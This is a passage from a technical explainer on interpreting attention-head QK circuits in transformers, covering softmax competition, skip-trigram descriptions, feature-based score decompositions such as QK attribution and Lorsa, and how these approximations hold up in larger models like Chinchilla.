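The first token's score then sets much of the threshold $c$ that other positions must exceed. Suppose "John" has a score of 3, "Mary" has 1 and the first token has 8. The head gives "John" 7.4 times as much attention as "Mary", but only 0.7% of its total attention. An explanation that leaves out the first token would put John's share at 88%.

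The threshold also determines how a head responds to repetition. If the first token has a score of 5 and the word "games" has a score of 0, one copy of "games" gets 0.7% of the attention and ten copies together get 6.3%. The total grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, so the head acts roughly as a counter. If the first token has a score of 0 and "games" has a score of 10, one copy already gets nearly all the attention and more copies add almost nothing, so the head acts roughly as a detector.

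This is one reason L10H7's token table can't show when the head switches on. McDougall and colleagues left out the start marker when they picked the most attended tokens to study, which is sensible for finding out what the head looks for. But predicting the head's attention weights also requires the marker's score and an explanation of how that score changes with the query.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

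An explanation of attention can simplify the softmax in several ways, and the choice depends on the question.

| Approach | What stays exact | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the difference between two positions' scores | The ratio of their weights | How much attention goes elsewhere |
| Linearise around the real pattern | The effect of very small changes | Large changes, especially in a saturated pattern |
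| Freeze the pattern | The weights on this text | Why the head attends where it does |
| Approximate the scores and run the real softmax | The competition between the approximate scores | How the errors in those scores combine |

The difference between two positions' attention scores is useful when a question has two clear candidates, such as why L10H7 attends more to "John" than to "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that the head's query and key biases had little effect on this difference. Apart from those biases, their breakdown by component accounts for the difference exactly, but it doesn't show how much attention the two names receive in total. The breakdown would be the same if they received only 1% between them.

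Freezing the attention pattern avoids the softmax. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used this to measure how much of an intervention's effect depends on attention. They copied part of the residual stream at one layer from one run of a model into another, then repeated the experiment with every head's attention weights from that layer onwards fixed at their values before the copy. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have depended on changes in the attention weights.

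Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction in the residual stream to copy. In maps of six models with up to a billion parameters, copying the learned direction usually changed the output more than copying the entire vector did, and sometimes had an effect where copying the entire vector had no significant one. Most of the extra effect came through attention. In one case, copying the learned direction drew attention to a position that received no extra attention when they copied the entire vector.

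If a researcher tests an account of a QK circuit by pushing the residual stream in a chosen direction, a large change in attention shows that the head can respond to that direction. However, the model's own activity may never push the residual stream that far. Copying the whole residual stream vector from a real run is a useful comparison.

Running the real softmax on approximate scores is the most demanding choice because it requires a score for every position. McDougall and colleagues did this in the test that recovered 25% of L10H7's effect. An error of 0.5 in a single score multiplies that position's weight relative to every other position by 1.65.

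Small errors can also add up across many competitors, even if they average zero, because exponentiating makes a score that is 1 too high matter more than one that is 1 too low. Suppose 1,000 competing scores are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an approximation replaces them all with their average. The true sum of their exponentials is about 1.65 times the approximate sum. A position with a score of 6 would receive about 0.20 of the attention, but the approximation would give 0.29. Replacing each token's varied contexts with one fixed vector can cause this error, because it removes much of the variation in the scores.

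### Whether a one-layer model is a list of skip-trigrams

Competition is also the subject of a dispute about the simplest models. Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer model without MLPs as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram predicts the next token from the current one, and a skip-trigram is a rule of the form "A ... B, then C", such as "keep ... in, then mind". They wrote that researchers can find both kinds of rule in the weights without running the model.

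Other researchers objected that such a model can do things no list of these rules can do. Their example is a language with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model is given the first three letters and has to predict whether the fourth is T or F. Neither of the first two letters helps on its own. When the first letter is A, T and F are equally likely.

If every rule makes its own contribution to the prediction, let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts by which the letters A, B, C and D favour T over F, and let $q$ be the bigram contribution from Q. The four strings require

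$$a + c + q > 0, \quad b + d + q > 0, \quad a + d + q < 0, \quad b + c + q < 0 .$$

Adding the first two inequalities shows that $a+b+c+d+2q$ is positive, while adding the last two shows that it is negative, so no set of skip-trigrams and bigrams can satisfy all of these inequalities.

A one-layer model with two heads can solve the task through competition. At Q, the heads have the following scores and outputs, and both give Q itself a very low score.

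| Token | Score in first head | First head writes | Score in second head | Second head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very low | Nothing | Very high | Nothing |
| B | Very high | Nothing | Very low | Nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |

If the string starts with B, the first head attends to B and writes nothing. If the string starts with A, the first head attends to C or D and writes the correct answer. The second head does the same for strings that start with B. The first head's entry for C suggests the rule "C ... Q, then T", which applies only when B is absent.

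The same effect might occur on a larger scale in a real model. A head that raises the probability of related nouns in news articles could also attend strongly to programming keywords and write nothing from those positions. A researcher reading the many noun rules in its table one at a time wouldn't notice that they are all switched off in computer code.

Defenders of the original description accept the example but think of it as competition between skip-trigrams. They compare the scores to the binding affinities of proteins. A protein that binds more strongly can block another, but the table of affinities is still correct and useful. Elhage and colleagues had also noted that the attention pattern depends on every source token through the softmax, but did not develop the point.

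The weights contain everything needed to predict a one-layer model's output, as long as the reader keeps the score table and the output table separate and applies the softmax between them. The mathematical objection is right about a list of independent rules, which leaves out this step. Critics and defenders still disagree about whether being able to predict the model amounts to understanding it. The critics argue that nobody can know what a single score does without knowing the other scores and which tokens tend to occur together. Defenders worry more about explanations tied to a particular set of texts, because those can fail on unfamiliar input. They suggest combining the full table with a list of tokens that occur together to see which rules block each other in practice.

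The choice of description can affect later research. A commenter on *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculated that earlier work on how heads share tasks went wrong by continuing to treat one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams. In the commenter's view, a model can seem to be squeezing in too many rules when it is running a different algorithm.

### Extracting rules that depend on absence and counts

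Evidence from GPT-2 Small suggests that blocking is common. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the behaviour of attention heads into readable rules in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They described what each head reads and outputs in terms of features, which are directions in activation space that respond to recognisable inputs. They did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few such directions.

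For a given output feature, every input feature has a value score, which measures how much attending to it raises the output. Every pair of input features has an attention score, which measures how strongly one at the query attends to the other at the key. The two kinds of score combine into three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule has a key feature with a positive value score that attracts the query's attention. One feature in the first layer responds to "If ... then".
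- An absence rule has a distractor, which attracts attention but doesn't raise the output. The feature stays quiet if the distractor is present.
- A counting rule depends on how often one feature appears, or on whether it appears more often than another.

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so each head has about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 query features that attended to it most. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by how much they affected the output feature on a small set of texts. Ranking by effect found more of the active cases with fewer rules but also gave more false positives.

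About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the output features well, though accuracy was lower in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules had to separate the texts on which a feature was most active from random texts on which it was inactive, and random texts seldom resemble the active ones. A text that matches a rule but contains a distractor would rarely appear in the sample. The prediction also left out the softmax, since it counted a feature as active whenever any matching pair was present.

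This test can miss tokens that lower a feature's activity by drawing attention away from other tokens. For example, one first-layer feature normally responds at the end of a web address, following the rule "`://` ... `com`". The token "twitter" has a higher attention score than "`://`" (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is −0.007, against 0.119 for "`://`". When "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away and the feature's activity drops. The lost attention probably causes the drop, rather than anything the head reads from "twitter", because the value score of "twitter" is close to zero.

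Friedman and colleagues found possible distractors for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer and for a majority across all layers. These figures are rough because they come from the weights and cover only the strongest pair for each feature. In real text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor. Activity was lower on average in those examples, but other differences between the texts could have contributed.

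A more direct test added the distracting word to the start of texts that already matched a first-layer rule. The average activity fell with each added copy, up to four. This supports the critics' point about reading skip-trigrams one at a time. The distractors can be found in the weights, as the defenders would expect, but only by comparing the attention scores of different keys.

Counting rules were harder to extract, and Friedman and colleagues report only a few examples. In one, a feature of L0H10 became more active when "games" appeared several times. A head can also compare counts. If it attends equally to all opening and closing brackets, and each opening bracket contributes a value of +1 and each closing bracket −1, its output is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, divided by the total number of brackets.

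The rules assume that the feature that attracts attention also changes the output. A head could instead attend to a position because of its distance and change the output based on the meaning of the token there, and the search would miss that rule. The rules also use one feature at each position, while a real attention score adds up contributions from many pairs of features. For example, the pair "if ... then" may contribute a positive score that a positional term cancels when the words are far apart.

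### Learning scores through the softmax

Researchers can train new features to reproduce the attention pattern instead of extracting rules from existing features. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at this at Anthropic, called QK diagonalisation. It presents the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

The method passes a head's query and key vectors through two separate encoders. Each encoder produces a list of feature activities, and the first query feature interacts only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on. In the simplest version, the reconstructed score and pattern are

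$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_f u_f(q_i)\, v_f(k_j), \qquad \hat A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\hat s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\hat s_{ik}}},$$

where $u_f$ and $v_f$ are the activities of feature $f$ at the query and the key. With 1,000 features on each side, allowing every pair to interact would give a million terms, while this design has only 1,000. Training minimises the squared error between the reconstructed and real patterns, with penalties that encourage few features to be active at once.

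Comparing the patterns after the softmax lets training ignore any error shared by all the scores for a query, and it trains the features to reproduce the competition between positions. Jermyn and colleagues tried a variant that predicts the attention weights directly, without a softmax. This variant can't represent competition, because each predicted weight depends only on its own query and key. In the toy text, a second "Mary" lowers the weight on the first, but the variant would have to predict the same weight for the first "Mary" whether or not the second was there.

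When $u_f$ and $v_f$ were single numbers, Jermyn and colleagues had difficulty bringing the normalised squared error on real patterns down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. If the normalisation is the usual one, even an error of 0.25 leaves about a quarter of the variation in the pattern unexplained.

In almost every version tested, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect on the scores. Many were easy to interpret and more specific than plain token matching. Some handled induction on surnames, others on words for directions in space, and others on syllables in words that start with C or K. Adding more features didn't reduce the error. The additional features were mostly inactive when training on one head at a time. Training on all the heads in a layer together made them active, but they tended to cancel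 out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them.

Jermyn and colleagues couldn't tell whether their training or the design caused this, but they suspected the design, because attention patterns may not reduce to a manageable number of interactions between single numbers. They therefore turned to features with a vector on each side, compared by a dot product, so that one feature can match many different values of the same kind.

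## Writing attention scores in terms of learned features

QK diagonalisation trains new features for the heads under study. Researchers can also take features that describe the residual stream in general and calculate from a head's weights how each pair interacts. The result is like a table of token pairs, but with features in place of tokens. Which features are active at each position depends on the text. For example, the vector at "Rose" might contain a feature for first names in "Mary Rose thanked" but not in a sentence about gardening.

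### Multiplying out the features

For each residual stream vector, a sparse autoencoder selects a few directions from a large dictionary, gives each one a strength, and adds them to a fixed bias vector. The sum only approximates the original vector, so an exact formula needs an error term:

$$x_i = \sum_f z_f(x_i)\, d_f + b + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $z_f(x_i)$ is its activity at position $i$, $b$ is the bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Using this for both positions in the bilinear form gives

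$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_f \sum_g z_f(x_i)\, z_g(x_j)\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon .$$

With 50 active features at each position, plus the bias and the error, the score is a sum of 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms. Researchers sort the terms by size and start with the largest.

The table below uses invented numbers for a text that has mentioned Aunt Sally and now reaches "Aunt" again. The query is at the second "Aunt" and the key is at "Sally".

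| Query feature | Key: "first name" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" | Key: bias and error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| "Aunt or uncle" | −0.3 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| Bias and error | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.3 | 2.9 | −0.2 | 4.0 |

Each cell for a pair of features is the product of two activities and a weight. For example, if "aunt or uncle" has an activity of 3, "name of an aunt or uncle" has an activity of 2, and the pair has a weight of 0.4, the cell is 2.4. All the cells add up to the score of 4.0.

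The column totals show what each key feature contributes. If the normalisation scale stayed the same, removing "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key would lower the score from 4.0 to 1.1. If a competing position had a score of 2, "Sally" would then receive 0.4 times as much attention as that position, down from 7.4 times as much.

### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues applied this decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku and called it QK attribution. They used it to extend attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a prediction on one prompt. Earlier attribution graphs took the attention patterns as given.

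The first step is to find out which heads carried the information. If feature $s$ at one position influences feature $t$ at a later position in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$z_s\, z_t\, \big(d_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_s\big)\, A^h ,$$

where $A^h$ is the attention from the later position to the earlier one. Kamath and colleagues call this the head loading. They trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so each connection passes through only one attention layer. With features further apart, the number of possible routes through successive heads would grow exponentially. The drawback of this design is that connections through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be specific to the prompt.

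For "Aunt Sally", the head loadings showed two transfers of information. A group of heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where features for a name preceded by "Aunt" became active. A small set of heads also carried "Sally" to the final "Aunt", where the model predicted "Sally" as the next token.

In the first group, the largest terms in the QK attributions paired "first name" features at the query with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key. The attributions for the second group showed a search for any name and another specifically for the name of an aunt or uncle.

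This differs from the textbook account of induction, in which the first head attends to the previous token whatever it is. Kamath and colleagues refer to a "previous token" head, but the interaction they found would also make a head attend to a title. In this prompt the title is the previous token, so the example can't show which one the head would attend to if they were different tokens.

To test the second transfer, they selected the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the final "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" up and down, but only in the input to these heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits still received the original vector, so the heads could copy "Sally" as before if they attended to it. When they removed the features from the keys, induction failed completely and the model predicted generic names for aunts.

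This is good evidence that these heads need the feature to find "Sally". It doesn't show that the list of interactions is complete, because removing one necessary contribution can break induction even if others matter.

Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to attend there and compensate, which may help explain the number of heads they had to edit. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't editing, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. Editing a single head might therefore change the prediction very little, even if the explanation of that head is correct.

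### Several reasons to attend to one token

A second prompt mentions visiting Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two interactions raised the attention score. "Mary" features at the query matched features at the key that indicate a token following "Mary", and "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the query and key matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak.

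The weak cross terms show that one property of the query and one of the key can't account for the score. If they could, every cell in the table would be the product of a row number and a column number, so the product of the two diagonal cells would equal the product of the other two. The diagonal contributions are 2 and 3 and the others are almost 0, so the products are 6 and about 0, which means the table has a rank of at least 2.

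Only the first interaction is induction in the standard sense. An account based on that match alone would omit the second interaction and the query bias, which favours names in general. Kamath and colleagues call even their own account a dramatic oversimplification because several other interactions also contributed.

QK attribution can also find relationships that are harder to guess in advance. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku used two groups of heads to compare the colour with the fruit. The pairing of "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of one group and lowered those of the other, while "red" and "banana" had the opposite effects. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

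### What remains approximate

QK attribution removes the assumption that a token has the same vector in every text. The features at "Sally" include what earlier layers added about "Aunt", which an effective embedding can't contain. But the other simplifications remain, and the autoencoder introduces a new one.

Writing attention scores in terms of learned features introduces reconstruction error. Including the error terms makes the sum exact, but nobody can interpret them, and errors on the query and key sides compound. If the features capture 80% of the part of each vector that a head uses, the terms that pair features with features supply only 64% of the score. A head reads only a small part of the residual stream, and the error there may be much larger or smaller than the error in the whole stream.

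Error also limited one of Kamath and colleagues' own examples, a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. They found that certain heads attended to answers with an active "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

The linearised normalisation has the same drawback as a frozen scale. Removing a feature would also change the scale, so a term doesn't exactly equal the amount the score would lose.

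The "Aunt Sally" analysis also leaves out position. With rotary embeddings, a term calculated for one pair of positions doesn't carry over to a pair further apart, but the decomposition would stay exact if it used the matrix for each pair's distance.

To account for competition between positions in the softmax, a researcher has to compare each position's list of terms with the others by hand, including the negative terms.

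The last limitation is that an attribution covers only one prompt. The weights $d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g$ are the same for every text, but the attribution multiplies them by the feature activities on that prompt and shows only the terms that are large there. Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels for heads describe what the heads do on the prompt being studied, and that the heads probably have other roles elsewhere.

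### Finding a subspace for a chosen feature

An autoencoder's dictionary may not divide information the way an attention head does. Lee and colleagues' February 2026 method, contrastive covariance, compares queries and keys directly instead. It starts from a property that the researcher suspects the head is matching.

For each query $q$, they collect keys $k^+$ that match the query on this property and keys $k^-$ that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then calculate

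$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big] .$$

Each average records which query directions tend to occur with which key directions. Subtracting one from the other gives $\Delta C$ and cancels whatever the matching and non-matching pairs have in common. Singular value decomposition then breaks $\Delta C$ into paired query and key directions that carry the property, ordered by strength. The number of these pairs needed to capture 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the property occupies.

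Lee and colleagues first tested this on a small attention head trained on two known properties. The method found the right number of dimensions as long as both properties fitted into the head without overlapping. When they didn't fit, the head compressed them into shared dimensions, and the estimates became unreliable.

Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B pick out members of a category from a list, such as the fruits. Each of the five categories studied needed only one dimension. Swapping two keys' coordinates in the combined five-dimensional subspace moved far more attention from a token in the requested category to one in another category than swapping random coordinates did. But some attention stayed where it was, so these heads also use information outside the subspace.

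The second example was a set of statements about which object is in which box, followed by a question about one object. Some heads used both the order in which the objects appeared and the identity of the object. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten, so a feature with a single number on each side would be too small to describe the identity match. Changing both subspaces moved most of the attention to another box, while changing only one moved less.

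The subspaces also split the score. Lee and colleagues write the query as

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{identity}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

and take the dot product of each part with the keys. The three results add up to the real score, so the last part shows how much remains unexplained at each token. If the first two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one the researcher removes first. In one example, this split revealed that each property had favoured a wrong box, which the final attention pattern could easily have hidden.

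This method takes less work than listing thousands of feature pairs, but the researcher has to know what to look for. It would be a good way to test a suspected match in L10H7, for example, but not to find an unexpected one.

### Using the head's own directions

Singular value decomposition also works on a head's weights alone, without any text. It rewrites the QK matrix of a head with 64 dimensions as

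$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j) .$$

Each query direction $u_k$ interacts with only one key direction, $v_k$, so the score is a sum of 64 terms, with no reconstruction error.

The directions are hard to interpret because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other, while the directions for "first name" and "name of an aunt" need not be. If two singular values are equal, the decomposition also isn't unique, because applying the same rotation to the left and right pairs of singular vectors gives the same matrix. Two equally strong interactions like those in "Aunt Mary Sue" could therefore come out as an arbitrary mixture.

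In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested whether a model needs all these directions for a particular task. They decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, including their biases, and gave each direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. They trained these weights to remove as many directions as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the original model low. In the OV and MLP matrices, they replaced what they removed with activity from an altered prompt.

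| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy after removal | Original accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary sentences | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a larger number | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The few remaining directions preserve much of the behaviour on two of the tasks. The low exact match for numbers shows that the simplified model often behaves differently from the original, although a different number can also be correct. The selected directions gave a much lower KL divergence than those with the largest singular values. This makes sense, because a large $\sigma_k$ contributes little to the scores if the text rarely activates its two directions.

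These results can't show how well a few directions explain attention. Ahmad and colleagues simplified every type of matrix together, so the table has no figure for QK circuits alone. The table also doesn't compare the KL divergence with an ablation baseline, and the weights apply only to the task used to train them.

The score formula also assumes a fixed $W_{QK}$. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep one fixed bilinear form for this kind of analysis when a model has biases or rotary embeddings.

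### Training a dictionary to reproduce attention

An ordinary autoencoder is trained to reproduce everything in the residual stream, including information that a head doesn't use. In *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) instead trained features to reproduce attention patterns. They argued that much of the variation in queries and keys affects only scores that are already so low that the softmax gives them almost no weight.

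They applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small in two stages:

1. Train one dictionary for queries and another for keys, with 2,400 features each. Both read the normalised residual stream and produce queries or keys for all twelve heads in the layer. The main training goal is to match the real attention patterns.
2. Calculate the weight between every query feature and every key feature in each head, which gives about 69 million entries. Then learn which entries can be set to zero without spoiling the patterns.

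The second stage removed more than 99.9% of the entries, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. Each dictionary had only 14 to 20 features active at a time. When Wynroe and Sharkey trained dictionaries to reproduce the queries and keys themselves, they needed about 16,000 features to get similarly accurate patterns, although they spent less time on that comparison. This supports their view that attention depends on only a small part of what the residual stream contains.

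A query feature that was active on a large share of tokens made several heads attend to the start-of-text marker. Features like this could explain how a head's attention to its resting place changes with the query, a problem left over from the softmax that a table of content words doesn't address.

The method also recovered part of what L10H7 does. On the John-and-Mary sentences, the most active pair in this head linked a query feature for places where a name is likely with a key feature for names. The same pair was the most active one in L10H0, which copies names, whereas L10H7 suppresses them. This fits the separation of QK and OV circuits, since two heads can attend to the same tokens and have opposite effects on the output. But a general match on names doesn't explain why "John" and "Mary" would receive different scores. L10H7 attends more to the name that the model is predicting, so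 other pairs must account for the difference.

When Wynroe and Sharkey put the reconstructed patterns back into the model, they recovered almost all the performance lost by setting the patterns to zero. They show these results only in charts, and they note that zeroing the patterns did little harm. Between 80% and 95% of the dictionary features stopped activating during training. This might mean that attention uses few features, but Wynroe and Sharkey thought imperfect training could also be the cause. Many of the surviving features and pairs were hard to interpret.

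### Replacing the attention layer

All of these methods explain the original heads, but a head may not be the right unit, because one head can do several unrelated jobs and several heads can share one job. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* by training Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a replacement for the whole attention layer.

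Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 heads replace the 12 in each layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama 3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active. Training minimises the difference between the replacement's output and the original layer's.

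He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional QK circuits too, but performance dropped sharply as they reduced the number of dimensions, so they kept the circuits at full size and saved parameters by letting groups of heads share them. Their results agree with those of Lee and colleagues, who needed up to ten dimensions for one match, and suggest that pairs of numbers are too limited for many attention scores.

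One Lorsa head in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you". Its query features identify the current token, and its key features identify a "you" that followed the same token earlier. Two of the original heads contribute almost equally to this function. About a quarter of Lorsa heads similarly combine contributions from several original heads, so explaining the original heads one at a time would split each of these functions across several explanations.

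In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna) announced a public tool based on this approach. OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, had combined Lorsa with replacements for the MLP layers of Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the features that contribute most to the attention score, both individually (like the totals in the "Aunt Sally" table) and in query–key pairs (like the table's cells).

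The lists explain where the replacement attends, which may differ from where the original model attends. Lorsa's training compares outputs, so a replacement can succeed by reading similar information from a different position. Neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which presents the tool, gives a figure for how closely the Qwen replacement matches the model. Anthropic had a related difficulty with an earlier replacement layer for attention. According to an update on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, the results were always somewhat messy, and the researchers had no clear quantitative metric for choosing between designs.

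### What the reported figures measure

None of these studies gives the share of a single head's behaviour that its features explain on ordinary text.

| Method | What the main results measure | Why they don't give that share |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Changes in attention and predictions after editing features | Each test uses one prompt and many heads |
| Contrastive covariance | Attention moved by changing a subspace | The prompts are artificial and the features are chosen in advance |
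| Singular vectors | Agreement with the original model after removing most directions | The test covers three tasks and simplifies all components together |
| Dictionaries trained on attention | Loss and KL divergence with reconstructed patterns | The dictionaries cover all the heads in a layer, and the results appear only in charts |
| Lorsa | How well automated descriptions fit its heads | A readable replacement can still differ from the original |

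On the last measure, Lorsa scored higher than sparse autoencoders in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

The tests of dictionaries trained on attention come closest to the one McDougall and colleagues ran on L10H7, because they replace the attention pattern and measure the effect on the model's output. A direct comparison would recalculate L10H7's scores from feature pairs alone, without the error terms, apply the softmax and measure the share of the head's effect explained, relative to mean ablation. The result could be compared with the 25% explained using predicted tokens and the 61% explained after fitting two numbers per token.

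## Testing the approximations in larger and newer models

The 25% and 61% figures for L10H7 describe one head in a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The same approximations could fail in a current model for three reasons. A head may have many more layers before it, so its inputs contain more context and a fixed vector per token fits them less well. Several heads may share one behaviour, so explaining one head would explain only part of that behaviour. Or the model may compute its keys differently, which changes the formula.

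No published study seems to have measured how much of the effect a single QK approximation explains at each size in a series of models. In the closest studies, researchers either changed the models, as when they removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL, or compared models that differ in more than size, as Adler and colleagues did.

A cleaner test could use the Pythia models, which differ in size but share a basic design and training data. Comparing heads at different depths within one model, and heads at similar depths across models of different sizes, would help separate the effects of depth and size. For now, the evidence comes from replications, case studies and counts of important heads.

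### Copy suppression outside GPT-2 Small

In the most direct replication, McDougall and colleagues repeated the L10H7 token-table calculation for every head in GPT-2 Medium. They separately measured how strongly each head pushed against the correct name in the John-and-Mary sentences. The two heads that stood out most in the tables were among the three that pushed hardest.

GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so the chance that two heads picked at random would both be in the top three is about 1 in 24,500. The table is therefore useful for finding copy-suppression heads in a larger model of the same family. But McDougall and colleagues didn't report recalculated attention for these heads, so we don't know whether the formula predicts their attention better or worse than it predicts L10H7's (25%).

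They also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models. This evidence comes from the heads' behaviour on John-and-Mary sentences and repeated random tokens, not from weight tables. Pythia differs from GPT-2 in two ways that might matter. Its developers trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and it has separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

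One of McDougall and colleagues' speculative explanations for copy suppression is that some heads might form to counteract GPT-2's shared matrix, which pushes the model towards predicting the current token again. This could explain why the strongest examples came from models with a shared matrix, but not why Pythia, which doesn't have one, has such heads at all. The weaker effect in Pythia may therefore have nothing to do with size. McDougall and colleagues say they don't have a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in these other models.

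*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for suppressing heads in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, it selected the head for which replacing the output with an average most weakened the preference for the correct name over a repeated one. From the final position, these heads' average attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name was 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527, respectively. Attention doesn't fall steadily with model size, and because these figures cover only one head per model, a lower value could mean that other heads contribute to the suppression. The selected heads suppress the wrong name, whereas L10H7 suppresses the right one on similar sentences, so they may not share a mechanism with it.

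### Three dimensions in Chinchilla 70B

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads, may be the largest model in which researchers have tested a simplified QK circuit in detail. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They needed a large model because the 1-billion and 7-billion versions scored about chance (25% and 26%) when they had to name the correct letter, while the 70-billion version scored 68%.

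Some of the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer attend from the final position to the letter of the correct option and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues call these correct letter heads. About 2,600 heads and MLP layers come before the most influential one, L40H62, so splitting its score into contributions from earlier components would give more than 6 million products, compared with 17,424 for L10H7.

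Lieberum and colleagues simplified the queries and keys directly instead:

1. Collect each head's queries at the final position and its keys at the letters A, B, C and D from 1,024 prompts.
2. Subtract the average query $\bar q$ and the average key $\bar k$, leaving the parts $q_\delta$ and $k_\delta$ that vary.
3. Find the three directions that account for the most variation in these parts, and discard the rest.
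4. Recalculate the attention and measure the effect on the answer.

The second step splits the score into four terms:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q_\delta \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta .$$

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they can't help the head choose between them. Of the other two, only the last contained significant information about which letter was correct.

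Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation in the queries and keys, yet using only those directions left the heads' direct effect largely unchanged. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted the simplified attention from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different correct answer, it changed the answer as effectively as the full attention did.

Four points always fit into three dimensions once their average has been subtracted, so the number three is less surprising than it looks. The keys for the four letters did form the corners of a tetrahedron. This result shows that the head uses nearly the same four keys in every prompt, but not what the three directions mean.

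Lieberum and colleagues tested the approximation on altered prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options or leaving out the introductory sentence made no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the simplified attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in similar directions but lay closer to their averages. The three directions therefore seem to encode partly a position in a list and partly the particular letters A to D. When the options were labelled with numbers, Chinchilla itself performed badly and these heads seemed to contribute little, so that test provides little evidence about the approximation.

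A model with 80 layers can thus contain heads that a very small approximation describes well on one kind of text. The approximation failed when the text changed, as did approximations of the two-layer bracket models that Friedman and colleagues studied, so this weakness isn't specific to large models. Lieberum and colleagues also took the queries and keys from real runs instead of predicting them from the weights, which would be harder in a model with more layers.

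### Induction on features

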